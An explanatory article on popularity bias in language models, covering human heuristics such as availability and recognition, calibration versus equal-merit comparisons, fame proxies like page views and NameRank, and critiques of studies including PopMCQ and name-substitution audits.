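# Popularity bias in language model judgments and forecasts

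## What is popularity bias, and when is it a mistake?

Popularity bias in a language model is a tendency to favour well-known people, firms, products and places more than their merit justifies when the model ranks, recommends or predicts. Merit here means whatever the model is supposed to be judging, such as the quality of a vacuum cleaner, the population of a city or a candidate's chance of winning an election. The term predates language models and comes from research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or songs to users. That field never settled on one definition. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) reports that some researchers use the term for lopsided recommendations and others for the lopsided data from which a system learns.

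Language models may acquire such a bias in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when they learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus. The corpus names some entities (people, firms, rivers or any other named things that one can judge) far more often than others. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) defines an entity's exposure as the number of times its name and aliases occur in the training text. An entity's popularity is the attention the public pays to it, measured outside the model, for example by views of its Wikipedia page. More popular entities usually have more exposure, but not always.

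Both are very uneven. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) counted a year of page views for the roughly 41,000 rivers that have an English Wikipedia article. A third of the views went to 81 rivers, or 0.2% of the rivers counted. Among some 7,300 car models, 267 drew a third of the views. The many entities that hardly anyone looks up or writes about are called the long tail. There is no agreed point where the tail begins. *TailNLG* (2026) starts it below the top 20% of entities, which account for 80% of the claims recorded in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

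### Knowing more, naming more often, rating too highly

A model may know more about famous entities, name them more often, or rate them too highly. People often confuse these, but a model can do the first two without overrating famous entities.

There is good evidence that language models know more about famous entities. Braslavski and colleagues had three language models describe 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, split the descriptions into single facts, and used another model to check each fact against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 74% to 88% of GPT-5's English statements about the most-viewed entities, depending on the subject, and 50% to 63% of those about the least-viewed. For the much smaller Llama-3-8B, support fell from 58% for the most-viewed rivers to 25% for the least-viewed. The size of the gap depends on the evidence given to the checker. When the checker also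 had search results, GPT-5's gap on rivers shrank from 24 points to 13, mostly because its score on the most-viewed rivers fell.

Models are also not always more reliable on subjects they know more about. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compares 600 entities in three bands of popularity. From the least to the most popular band, GPT-5.4's recall (the share of the known facts that it produced) rose from 34% to 47%, while its precision (the share of its statements that were right) fell from 69% to 62%. Both figures rose for DeepSeek V3.2, and neither changed much for Llama 4 Scout. According to *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), larger models differ from smaller ones mainly in recalling facts about more obscure subjects.

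A model can produce more facts about one entity than another without rating it higher. For example, it could produce thirty true facts about the Rio Grande and five about the River Yare, and still answer correctly when someone asks which is longer. But the difference can bias ratings indirectly. A model with little information about an obscure entity still has to base its rating on something, and it may rate the entity lower because so little is recorded about it.

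Naming famous entities more often is not in itself an error. A user who asks for five good novels may well want novels that other people have read. *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024) accepts higher rates of popular recommendations, and considers them biased only when popularity starts to "limit the value of the system" or to harm someone. By its measure, this happens when the recommended items are on average more popular than the items the user already likes. Chart hits are therefore a suitable recommendation for someone who plays them all day, but not for someone who plays obscure folk records.

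A model overrates something only if there is a correct answer and the model gets it wrong. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) defines popularity bias in multiple-choice questions as a tendency to select popular options over less popular correct ones. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats bias in general as systematic, reproducible deviation from correct answers, in tasks where the correct answer can be computed. This standard works for the populations of cities, but it is harder to apply to the quality of novels or the outcome of a single future election.

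### The human precedents

Psychologists had already studied this problem in people. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how common a class of things is, or how probable an event is, by how easily examples come to mind. They called this rule of thumb the availability heuristic. It is usually sensible, because people recall frequent things more easily than rare ones, but it misleads when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

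Fame makes names easier to recall. In one study, listeners heard recorded lists of 39 names, each with 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Listeners asked to write down the names they remembered recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 listeners judged whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. This supports the idea that easy recall distorts judgment, but it leaves open whether fame inflates opinions of quality, because the listeners weren't asked about quality.

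Familiarity can also help people judge correctly. In *Models of Ecological Rationality*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) describe the recognition heuristic, in which a person who recognises only one of two objects infers that it has the higher value on whatever they are judging. They asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. Two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans answered correctly. All the Germans had heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio, which helped them choose the right city.

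Recognition is all or nothing, whereas availability depends on recall and comes in degrees. A language model's exposure to a name also comes in degrees, from a few mentions to millions, so the recognition heuristic does not apply to models exactly, but its logic does. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) includes mention frequency among the cues that models may use to judge a city's population, since cities mentioned more often may be larger. This is the Germans' shortcut with "mentioned more often" in place of "recognised".

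### When familiarity is a good guide

Whether popularity bias is a mistake depends on how often the familiar option is right. If the better-known city is the larger one in 80 of 100 pairs, someone who always chooses it scores 80% without knowing anything else about the cities. Goldstein and Gigerenzer call this proportion the recognition validity. They calculate it as R / (R + W), using only pairs in which one object is recognised and the other is not. R is the number of these pairs in which the recognised object is the right answer, and W is the number in which it is the wrong one.

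For American students judging the sizes of German cities, the validity was about 80%. Suppose a person with that validity recognises 50 of 100 cities, always picks a familiar city over an unfamiliar one, and picks the larger of two familiar cities 60% of the time. About half of all possible pairs contain one familiar city, a quarter contain two, and a quarter contain none. In the last quarter, the person has to guess. The expected score is 0.505 × 0.8 + 0.247 × 0.6 + 0.247 × 0.5, or nearly 68%. A person who recognises all 100 cities but is no better at comparing familiar ones scores 60%, because recognition no longer distinguishes between the cities.

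Goldstein and Gigerenzer argue that recognition tracks population because newspapers mention larger cities more often. They counted articles in the *Chicago Tribune* that mentioned each large German city. The counts had a correlation of 0.70 with the cities' populations and 0.79 with the share of Chicago residents who recognised the name. Recognition was less strongly correlated with population, at 0.60, than with newspaper coverage. Large cities that got little coverage, such as Essen and Dortmund, had low recognition rates. This is the closest the older literature comes to the question about language models, which learn from their training text as people learn from newspapers. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) makes the connection directly, and presents language models as a new source for the kind of everyday statistics that Gigerenzer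 once gathered by counting company names in newspapers.

The validity of familiarity as a cue varies with the subject. Among residents of Berlin, Goldstein and Gigerenzer found a validity of 0.95 for the population of Indian cities, 0.85 for the height of mountains, 0.68 for the size of American banks and 0.64 for the size of seas. Chance is 0.50. Familiarity can also be manipulated, since a firm can make its name better known by buying advertising instead of improving its product.

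Repetition alone can make judgments less accurate. In another of their experiments, Germans came to the laboratory four times over about a month and compared the sizes of American cities, some of which they had never heard of before the first session. As the unfamiliar names were repeated, participants more often judged those cities to be larger than ones they already knew before the study (in 9.6% of such pairs in the first session and 17.2% in the last). Their accuracy on repeated questions fell from 74.8% to 71.3%. The effect was small, and there were only 16 participants, but the experiment isolates the influence of exposure because the names became more familiar while the cities stayed the same size.

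Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) reviewed later research and concluded that people follow recognition more when its validity is high and less when it is low or impossible to determine. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) describes Gigerenzer's wider position, which is that biases often come from using a sound heuristic in an environment that does not suit it. Tversky and Kahneman would have agreed with some of this. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they called such heuristics "highly economical and usually effective", though they emphasized the errors.

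### Two tests, and how they can disagree

If fame is sometimes real evidence, a model that rates famous entities higher may be making a mistake or reasoning well. There are two natural ways to check, and they test different things.

The equal-merit gap is the difference between a judge's ratings of famous and obscure entities of equal merit. The judge can be a person or a model.

The other test is calibration. A judge is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. For ratings on a scale, the equivalent is that entities rated 55 have an average merit of 55.

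Group calibration requires this to hold separately among famous entities and among obscure ones. Otherwise, ratings that are too high for famous entities and too low for obscure ones can cancel out in the average.

For forecasts, researchers often also report the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better.

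Now take a judge who expects a merit of 60 from famous entities and 40 from obscure ones. The judge also gets a signal about each entity, say a quick look at the product, which is noisy but right on average. The rating gives equal weight to each:

rating = ½ × expectation + ½ × signal

Suppose a famous entity and an obscure one both have a true merit of 50, and their signals average 50. The famous one therefore gets 55 on average and the obscure one 45, an equal-merit gap of 10.

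Suppose famous entities really do average 60 and obscure ones 40. Suppose also that merit within each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, as do the errors in the signal. Weighting the expectation and the signal equally is then the best rule available, and the judge is well calibrated in both groups, even though its ratings look prejudiced. For example, every famous entity with a rating of 55 had a signal of 50. Some of them do have a merit of 50, but because their group averages 60, a signal of 50 is more often too low than too high. Their average merit is 55, which matches their rating.

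The two tests give different results because they group the entities differently. The equal-merit gap compares the ratings of entities with the same true merit, while calibration compares the true merits of entities with the same rating. The table shows the results for this judge, for the same judge with wrong expectations, and for a judge who ignores fame and uses only the signal.

| Judge and world | Average ratings at true merit 50 | Equal-merit gap | Group calibration |
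| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses fame; groups really average 60 and 40 | 55 and 45 | 10 | Holds |
| Uses fame; both groups really average 50 | 55 and 45 | 10 | Fails: famous 5 too high, obscure 5 too low |
| Signal alone; groups really average 60 and 40 | 50 and 50 | 0 | Fails: of entities rated 50, the famous average 55 and the obscure 45 |

So whether a judge treats the groups equally does not establish whether it is making a forecasting error. Ignoring fame can reduce accuracy. When the groups really differ, the judge who uses fame has an average squared error of 50, compared with 100 for the judge who relies on the signal alone. A judge who ignores fame but sensibly pulls every rating toward the overall average of 50 can lower the average squared error to about 67.

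The equal-merit gap still puts the obscure entity at a disadvantage. In this example, it is as good as its rival but, with independent signals, gets the lower rating about 92 times in 100. If the ratings decide who wins a single prize or which one product a shopper sees, a 10-point gap nearly excludes the obscure entity, even though every rating is a sound forecast.

A defensible gap should also shrink as the evidence improves. If the signal's errors had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, the best rule would give the expectation a weight of one fifth, and the gap would fall from 10 to 4. A judge whose gap stayed at 10 would be giving reputation too much weight.

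Group calibration has its own weakness, because the result depends on the choice of questions. Abdallah and colleagues pooled results from their models and found average confidence of 54% to 59% whether the chosen answer was obscure or famous, while accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular. The large gap between confidence and accuracy partly reflects how they built the questions. In several sets, they deliberately made the wrong options more popular than the right one, so a model that chose a very famous answer was almost bound to be wrong. The models did fail to lower their confidence on those questions, but only a more natural sample can show how badly calibrated they are on ordinary questions, where the famous answer is often correct.

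## How can fame be separated from merit?

To test for popularity bias, researchers need a measure of fame and a way to vary fame while merit stays the same. They can't measure fame directly, so they use a popularity proxy, a measurable stand-in such as page views or citations. Different proxies often give different rankings, so a study's results can depend on which one it uses.

### Page views, name counts, citations and market value

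Wikipedia page views are a common measure of fame because they are public and cover every kind of entity that has an article. Abdallah and colleagues were comparing 22 models, so they also wanted a measure that did not depend on any one model's training text. But how often people look something up can differ from how often it appears in the text models learn from.

Counting names in the training text is more direct than using page views, but most developers don't publish that text. The two measures also agree less than one might expect. A rank correlation of 1 means two measures put entities in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Mozafari and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.76 between page views and name counts in the training text of OLMo, a family of fully open models. However, they had kept only the most and least mentioned entities of each type, which raises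 the correlation. Among the least mentioned entities alone, the correlation was 0.10. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared page views with mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles for 35,868 entities and found a correlation of 0.35. Part of that disagreement is probably noise from the small sample of text, in which ESPN and Dell Technologies each appeared only once.

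Name counts have errors too. A search for "US" can match the pronoun "us". Mozafari and colleagues had GPT-4.1 discard any alias that could mean something else, which prevents false matches but loses some real mentions. Searching for names also misses references such as "she" or "the company". *LMEnt* (2025) used software to link these references to their entities, as well as following hyperlinks and recognising names. It counted 400 million mentions, of which only 115 million were hyperlinks, in a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

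Shared names can confuse the model as well as the researcher. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave GPT-2 XL, an early language model, only the word "Donald", and it put a 71% probability on "Trump" as the next word. The probability was still 34% when the sentence introduced Donald as the speaker's best friend. A model may therefore give an unknown Donald some of the famous one's associations. GPT-2 XL is tiny by current standards, so these percentages are a poor guide to newer models, but shared names remain ambiguous.

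Citation counts can measure fame only for research, and market value only for companies with traded shares. Both also partly measure merit, because good papers tend to attract citations and investors pay more for companies they expect to earn more. If a model rates highly cited papers above others, it may be responding to their fame or their quality, and citation counts alone can't show which.

Any of these measures can also cover the wrong period. Mozafari and colleagues stopped counting page views at the end of 2024, when OLMo's training text ends, because some entities, such as Greenland, become much more popular afterwards. A study that used today's page views would overstate how famous Greenland was in the model's training text.

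### NameRank: measuring fame by what models recognise

Researchers can also test which names models recognise. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) built a score called NameRank to do this for people, software, companies and research papers.

For each entity, 36 models receive one fixed request to say what they know about the name, or to answer "unknown" if they don't recognise it. The request includes a short description, for example identifying Wei Zhang as a mathematics professor at MIT who works on partial differential equations. This distinguishes people who share a name without revealing their achievements. The models range from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and they answer without a search engine.

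Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, acts as the judge. It compares each answer with a reference text about the entity and returns a yes or a no. A yes requires at least one specific, true fact that the model could neither have guessed nor taken from the description. Refusals, restatements of the description and invented biographies all count as a no. The score is the share of models that get a yes:

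NameRank = number of models that recognise the entity / 36

An entity that 4 of the 36 models recognise scores 4/36, or 0.11. Among the 4,685 entities tested, named machine-learning methods averaged 0.92, working researchers 0.40, and gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad 0.12. Li and Shi also tested invented names the same way to see how much a model could score by guessing. Invented people and products scored 0.02 or less. Invented papers scored 0.06, because a descriptive title lets a model guess what the paper is about.

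The scores depend somewhat on the judge. When Li and Shi had two other models judge a sample of the answers, the groups of entities stayed in the same order, but GPT-5.1 recorded a yes for 42% of the answers and Gemini for 57%.

NameRank shows that other proxies can fail badly for some kinds of entity. Two thirds of the entities had no English Wikipedia article, so page views could not rank them. Among those with an article, page views correlated strongly with NameRank for actors (0.83) and athletes (0.86), but hardly at all for computer science professors (0.11) and lesser-known researchers (0.05). Citations worked better for researchers but explained only about a fifth of the variation in their recognition. For 258 news events, peak page views predicted recognition much better than how long the attention lasted.

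The score can't distinguish very famous people from one another, since Nobel laureates in physics average 0.98 and Turing Award winners 0.97. It is also the same whether a model can state one fact about a person or a thousand.

Scores from different years aren't comparable either, because newer models recognise more names in general. Li and Shi found this when they looked at names from the author list of the DeepSeek-V3 technical report, which came out in December 2024. Models whose training data ended before then recognised 1% of the names, and later models recognised 12%. Recognition of comparison groups that had been known for years rose by 35 percentage points between the same two sets of models, so the report entering the training data may not explain the increase. The later models still didn't recognise most of the names on the report, so appearing in the training text is evidently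 not enough to make a name recognisable.

Asking models how well they know each entity would be simpler, but they can apparently report a name's general fame better than their own knowledge of it. Li and Shi asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro which of two entities they knew more about, over thousands of pairs. The three rankings correlated at about 0.90 with one another, but at only 0.53 to 0.61 with NameRank. Among entities that a model did know, its ranking was almost unrelated to how well it had described them.

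### How an unbiased model can seem to favour fame

Even with a perfect measure of fame, a correlation between fame and ratings is weak evidence of bias. Suppose a model rates 200 products on quality alone, giving high ratings to 90% of good products and 10% of poor ones. If 80 of the 100 famous products are good, but only 30 of the 100 obscure ones are, the model will give high ratings to 74 famous products and 34 obscure ones.

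| | Famous products rated highly | Obscure products rated highly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good products | 72 of 80 (90%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Poor products | 2 of 20 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| All products | 74 of 100 (74%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |

Overall, famous products are more than twice as likely as obscure ones to get a high rating, but the difference disappears when products of the same quality are compared.

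Regression with controls makes the same kind of comparison for many variables at once. It estimates how ratings change with fame among entities with the same measured merit. This rules out the explanation that famous entities are rated higher just because they are better, but only if the measure of merit is accurate.

Suppose the researchers don't know which products are good and rely on a reviewer who misjudges one in five, regardless of fame. Among the products the reviewer calls good, the same unbiased model as before gives high ratings to 58 of 68 famous ones (85%) and 23 of 38 obscure ones (61%). The gap appears because 14 of those 38 obscure products are actually poor, compared with 4 of the 68 famous ones.

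Collecting more data doesn't help. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated regressions whose control variables contain measurement error. The rate of false findings was highest in large samples with moderately reliable measures, sometimes approaching 100%. A large sample makes the leftover gap statistically significant even though it is still spurious. This is a serious problem for studies of language models, which can easily collect hundreds of thousands of ratings but often have only a rough measure of quality.

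Regression is still useful for comparing several influences on the same choice. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (*Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026) gave five small open models sentences with a blank, such as one about somebody who had just turned 45, and asked which of two first names fitted best. They drew the names from the 500 most common American baby names for each sex in the 1980s and the 2010s, and collected 300,000 answers. They analysed these with a mixed-effects regression, which allowed for differences between sentences.

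The results are in log-odds, where 0 means no influence and 0.7 roughly doubles the odds that the model picks a name.

| What favours a name | Range across five models | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coming first in the question | 0.91 to 3.09 | 1.83 |
| Being typically female | 0.25 to 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Being typical of the 1980s | −0.07 to 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Being a common name | 0.03 to 0.58 | 0.30 |
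| Being typically white | −0.06 to 0.19 | 0.08 |

Popularity had less influence than presentation order, gender and age, though it was very close to age. The ranking varied between models, and for Phi-3.5 Mini popularity (0.58) mattered more than gender (0.44). These rankings are rough because each number depends on the attribute's units, and because the paper's list of models doesn't match its results table for two of the five models.

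Popularity here means how many parents chose a name, which isn't fame. Jennifer is a common name, but it doesn't refer to one famous person. No name is the correct choice for a sentence about a birthday, so the study measures a preference and can't show that models overrate anything. Its most useful lesson for other studies is the size of the order effect, because a test that always put the famous option first would show a large preference for fame even in a model that had none.

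### Changing the name and nothing else

Researchers can separate fame from merit without measuring merit by keeping the text the same and changing only the name. If the text already determines the answer, any change in the model's judgment must come from the name.

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) separates fame from merit by putting different names into the same sentences. GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences for each of 12 tasks, with a placeholder for the name. In one task, models rate the quality of a company's products. A sentence reporting that customers found recurring defects in a company's flagship products should get a low rating whichever company it names. The audit inserted the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies into the sentences for their respective tasks, and tested 16 open-weight models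 in three languages with four styles of prompt. This produced 1.9 billion data points.

The bias score measures, in standard deviations, how much more favourably a model judges an entity than the average entity in the same sentence. Google had the highest score of any company at +0.82, followed by Microsoft at +0.69. The Venezuelan state oil company PDVSA had the lowest at −0.59, and TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant, scored −0.28. Western companies averaged 0.045 and those from the Global South −0.023. Among politicians, Jacinda Ardern scored +0.55 and Joe Biden +0.37, while Donald Trump scored −0.87 and Silvio Berlusconi −0.63. Politicians from the centre and left averaged 0.040 and those from the right −0.052.

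Because the sentences were artificial, Elbouanani and colleagues repeated the test with real news, social media posts and fact-checked statements. The scores from real and artificial sentences had correlations of 0.57 to 0.98, depending on the model, language and dataset.

The audit shows that names alone can shift judgments, but it doesn't measure fame. Very famous politicians appear at both extremes, which suggests that a name's effect depends on its reputation and not only on how well known it is. A study that averaged over all famous names could miss this, because the positive and negative shifts would partly cancel. For companies, Google's lead over the National Railways of Zimbabwe (−0.38) could reflect fame, nationality, industry or reputation. Isolating the effect of fame would require comparing companies that differ in fame but match on the other three.

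Elbouanani and colleagues also tried anonymisation, replacing every name with the letter X. Performance did not change significantly. It makes sense that it didn't fall, since the sentences contained all the information needed. The lack of improvement suggests that the shifts caused by names rarely changed enough answers to affect overall performance. But names could still lower performance on sentences about a few entities. Performance on sentences about North Korea was 0.10 below average on a scale from 0 to 1, and correcting that would hardly change a result pooled over hundreds of entities.

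Anonymisation is harder to interpret when the text doesn't settle the answer. An investor who reads that a company has announced a recall may reasonably want to know which company it is, so removing the name removes legitimate evidence along with the fame. Other details can also identify the company, as a mention of the iPhone would identify Apple. Both problems affect studies of investment advice that anonymise financial news.

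Some researchers invent the obscure competitor instead, as in experiments that set real skincare brands against made-up ones with the same specifications. An invented brand can't have a bad reputation that the model learned in training, and the researchers can make its stated quality equal to its rival's. However, an invented brand lacks the real one's track record, which a cautious shopper might fairly take into account. The design also compares known names with unknown ones, so it can't show whether a very famous brand has an advantage over a moderately famous one.

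Where there is a correct answer, researchers can leave the names in and balance the questions so that the more famous entity is the right answer in half the pairs. Always choosing the famous entity then scores 50%, the same as guessing. If a model gets 90% right when the famous entity is the correct answer and 60% when it isn't, the 30-point gap indicates a bias toward fame. This requires both halves to be equally difficult. If the more famous river is usually much longer when it is the right answer but only slightly shorter when it is the wrong one, even an unbiased model will do better when the famous river is correct. Tests that compare cities and rivers use balanced pairs. They show whether a model relies on fame, but not how often this causes errors in ordinary use.

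### Why a model's errors are misleading on their own

Counting how many of a model's mistakes favour a famous name cannot establish that the model overrates fame. A forecaster who always backs the favourite is wrong only when the favourite loses, so every mistake will look like overrating the favourite, even if backing favourites was the best policy available.

Suppose a forecaster gives the favourite an 80% chance in each of 100 matches, and 80 favourites win. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but someone who examines only the 20 upsets will see that every team given an 80% chance lost, while someone who examines only the other 80 matches will think the forecaster too timid.

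Statisticians call a version of this problem the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that even the best available forecasts can look bad when critics consider only the cases where something extreme happened. Grouping cases by the forecast, as a calibration test does, avoids the problem. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether anyone had predicted it. A forecaster who expects questions only on such days has a reason to exaggerate the chance of a shortage every day. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes the same flaw in some comparisons of AI weather models. These comparisons reward extreme predictions because they don't penalise false alarms. A benchmark made up only of upsets would similarly reward a model for always backing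 obscure names.

The way researchers write their questions can have the same effect. In one part of Abdallah and colleagues' PopMCQ benchmark, every wrong option was more popular than the right one. They report that in 99.8% of five models' errors on these questions, the model chose an option more popular than the correct one, but random guessing would have produced much the same figure.

Raw error counts can also make an unbiased model look biased toward obscure options. Suppose the famous option is right in 80 of 100 questions, and a model makes mistakes 10% of the time whichever option is right. It will wrongly choose the obscure option 8 times and the famous one only twice. Dividing each count by the number of chances to make that mistake, 8 of 80 and 2 of 20, gives 10% in both cases.

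## Do models choose the famous answer when they know the right one?

If a model doesn't know which of two rivers is longer, picking the famous one is a reasonable guess. That choice is harder to defend if the model can state both lengths and, by its own figures, the other river is longer. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann and colleagues looked for such contradictions by asking models separately for the comparison and for the figures.

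### Comparisons that contradict the model's own numbers

The study covers ten attributes: city and country populations, building and mountain heights, river lengths, stadium capacities, university enrolments, the atomic numbers of elements, the heat of chilli peppers and people's social media followings. Most attributes have a list of about 1,000 entities. The researchers started from the entities with the most page views, so they mostly compared very famous things with moderately famous ones and left out many obscure ones. They paired each entity with one random partner from the top half of its list and one from the bottom half, which gave a mix of easy and hard comparisons.

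The researchers tested ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). Each model answered every comparison 12 times, using six wordings, each with the two names in both orders. Three wordings asked for the larger entity and three for the smaller. The researchers also asked in three ways for each entity's number and kept the reply in which the model had the most confidence.

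All ten models would have done substantially better by comparing their own stated numbers than by answering directly. The smallest models' direct answers were barely more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models gave better direct answers, but their numbers were not always more accurate. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B ranked entities more accurately by their stated numbers than some much larger models did, yet did worse than those models when asked for the comparison. The two evidently had knowledge that they failed to use when answering directly.

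The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated. When a reply contained several numbers, the researchers kept the one closest to the truth, which made the numbers look more accurate without affecting the direct answers. Contradictions may also have nothing to do with fame. Most models did worse when asked for the smaller entity than for the larger one, and many changed their answer when the order of the two names was reversed.

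### How much of this is due to fame?

Fame is a weak clue to size in these lists. Someone who always judged the more popular entity to be larger would be right 57% of the time on average across the ten attributes. The rate is 68% for country pairs, 63% for city pairs and 50% for building pairs. It is only 24% for atomic numbers, because the best-known elements, such as hydrogen and carbon, are light.

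To separate fame from other influences, Lehmann and colleagues classified each answer by four yes-or-no properties:

- whether the more popular entity is the larger one
- whether the larger entity comes first in the question
- whether the larger entity's name has the closer association with words such as "longest" or "biggest"
- whether the model's own numbers put the two entities in the right order

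These give 16 combinations, and the researchers sampled the same number of answers from each. In the resulting subset, the more famous option is correct exactly half the time, regardless of the other three properties. For Qwen3-32B, this left 4,800 of 22,872 answers about cities and only 90 of 4,704 about countries.

They then measured the influence of each property with a risk ratio. For popularity it is:

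risk ratio = accuracy when the more popular entity is larger / accuracy when the more popular entity is smaller

A ratio of 1 means fame makes no difference. The ratios for popularity were about 1.1 to 1.25. For a model that gets 70% of the balanced comparisons right, a ratio of 1.1 means it is right about 73% of the time when the more famous option is correct and 67% when the less famous one is. With a ratio of 1.25, those figures are about 78% and 62%.

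These ratios reflect something closer to an inference that famous things are big, not just a habit of naming them. Half the wordings ask for the smaller entity, so a model with that habit would gain on questions about the larger entity and lose on those about the smaller one.

Presentation order mattered more than fame in every model. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger entity was in the position the model favoured. Word association mattered least, with ratios of about 1.05 to 1.15. Having the right numbers mattered more in larger models, with a ratio of about 1.5 in the largest.

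The popularity effect is small enough that a hidden factor could explain it. The researchers calculated how strong such a factor would have to be to account for each result. Even for the most robust popularity effects, a factor associated with both fame and correct answers by a ratio of about 1.6 would be enough. The order effect in Qwen3-1.7B would require a ratio of 3.3. One candidate is the unequal difficulty described earlier, because the subset does not balance the size gap between the two entities.

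### What size and step-by-step reasoning change

Larger models were better at deciding when to rely on their own numbers. The researchers built a simple statistical predictor of each model's choices. It used only the entities' relative popularity, their word associations and any preference for the first or second position, with no facts about the entities' sizes. On average it predicted 59% to 70% of a model's choices, depending on the model. It predicted the smallest models' choices better than those models' own numbers did, but for the larger models, the numbers were the better predictor. Order was the strongest of the three cues, so the predictor's success with small models is little evidence of the effect of fame in particular.

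The researchers then took the cases where the predictor and the model's numbers disagreed, and compared those where the model followed its numbers with those where it followed the cues. The 32-billion-parameter models tended to follow their numbers when these were far apart, and to follow the cues when the numbers were close together or changed with the wording of the question. The gap between the two stated numbers was 0.79 standard deviations larger when these models followed their numbers than when they followed the cues. In the 1-billion-parameter models, the difference was only 0.04.

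A sensible judge would use fame in roughly this way, giving it more weight when the other evidence is poor. But popularity also affected the largest models' direct answers in the balanced subset.

Step-by-step reasoning made a bigger difference. Lehmann and colleagues let the three Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before answering, with a limit of 1,024 tokens in total. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and agreement with the models' own numbers rose by almost as much. In the balanced subset, the influence of popularity, order and word association became negligible for the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, but popularity mattered about as much as before for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

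Reasoning models often failed to recall the two numbers and compare them consistently. Sometimes a model settled on an answer first and then produced numbers to support it, and sometimes its reasoning contained different numbers from the ones it gave when asked directly. When asked for the lengths of two rivers, Qwen3-32B gave 120 km for the Breg and 76 km for the Krka (the real lengths are 49 km and 73 km). When asked which was shorter, it wrote that the Krka was famous for its waterfalls, that longer rivers can have more such features, and that the Breg might be only about 30 km long. The Krka's fame helped it correctly choose the Breg, even though that choice contradicted its earlier numbers.

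So reasoning can remove most of the shortcut in at least two mid-sized models. But all three models come from one family, and the questions depend on definite numbers that a model can retrieve while reasoning, unlike a question about which of two novels is better.

### PopMCQ: the same question with different wrong answers

Abdallah and colleagues report a much stronger bias. Their benchmark, PopMCQ, contains 12,210 multiple-choice questions drawn from four existing sets of factual questions. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each question, some famous and some obscure, and the researchers scored each answer's popularity by Wikipedia page views. They then had models choose between the right answer and different selections of three wrong ones. In one example, the right answer is Marie de' Medici, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois, whose popularity score was nearly three times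 as high.

The 22 open models in the main experiment have 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They did not write out any reasoning. For each model, the researchers took the most probable of the letters A to D as its answer. The table shows the average accuracy in each of the six conditions, over all models and question sets.

| Condition | Wrong options | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Three at random | 42.5% |
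| Popular trap | The three most popular, all more popular than the right answer | 43.8% |
| Gradient | One high, one medium and one low in popularity, all above the right answer | 42.4% |
| Direct contest | The most popular one and two of medium popularity | 40.1% |
| Reverse | Three less popular than the right answer, where available | 43.3% |
| None of the above | The most popular one and the two least popular; "None of the above" is correct | 14.5% |

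The headline results, including a correlation of −0.89 between choosing correctly and the popularity of the chosen option, come from the popular trap. This correlation is poor evidence that fame leads models astray, because the correct answer in the trap is always the least popular of the four options, which produces a strong negative correlation almost automatically. Falcon-7B and Gemma-3-1B had correlations of −0.87 and −0.85 on the trap questions from MuSiQue, one of the four question sets, even though they were right only 26% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The 99.8% figure discussed earlier is uninformative for the same reason.

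This also undermines the claim that the bias persists as models grow. Within the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy in the trap rose from 37.4% to 57.8% between the smallest and the largest model, while the correlation barely changed, from −0.895 to −0.845. The correlation is about as strong for a model that is guessing as for one that is usually right, so it can't be used to determine whether size reduces the bias.

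### Does accuracy fall when the right answer is obscure?

Accuracy is a fairer test. If fame attracts models, they should do worse when the right answer is the least popular option than when it is the most popular. Llama-3-8B scored 45.5% on MuSiQue in the trap and 44.9% in the reverse condition, so its accuracy was no worse in the trap. The averages over all 22 models are similarly unhelpful to the claim of a strong bias:

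| Question set | Popular trap | Reverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EntityQuestions | 51.0% | 44.6% |
| Natural Questions | 44.7% | 44.7% |
| MuSiQue | 36.9% | 36.5% |
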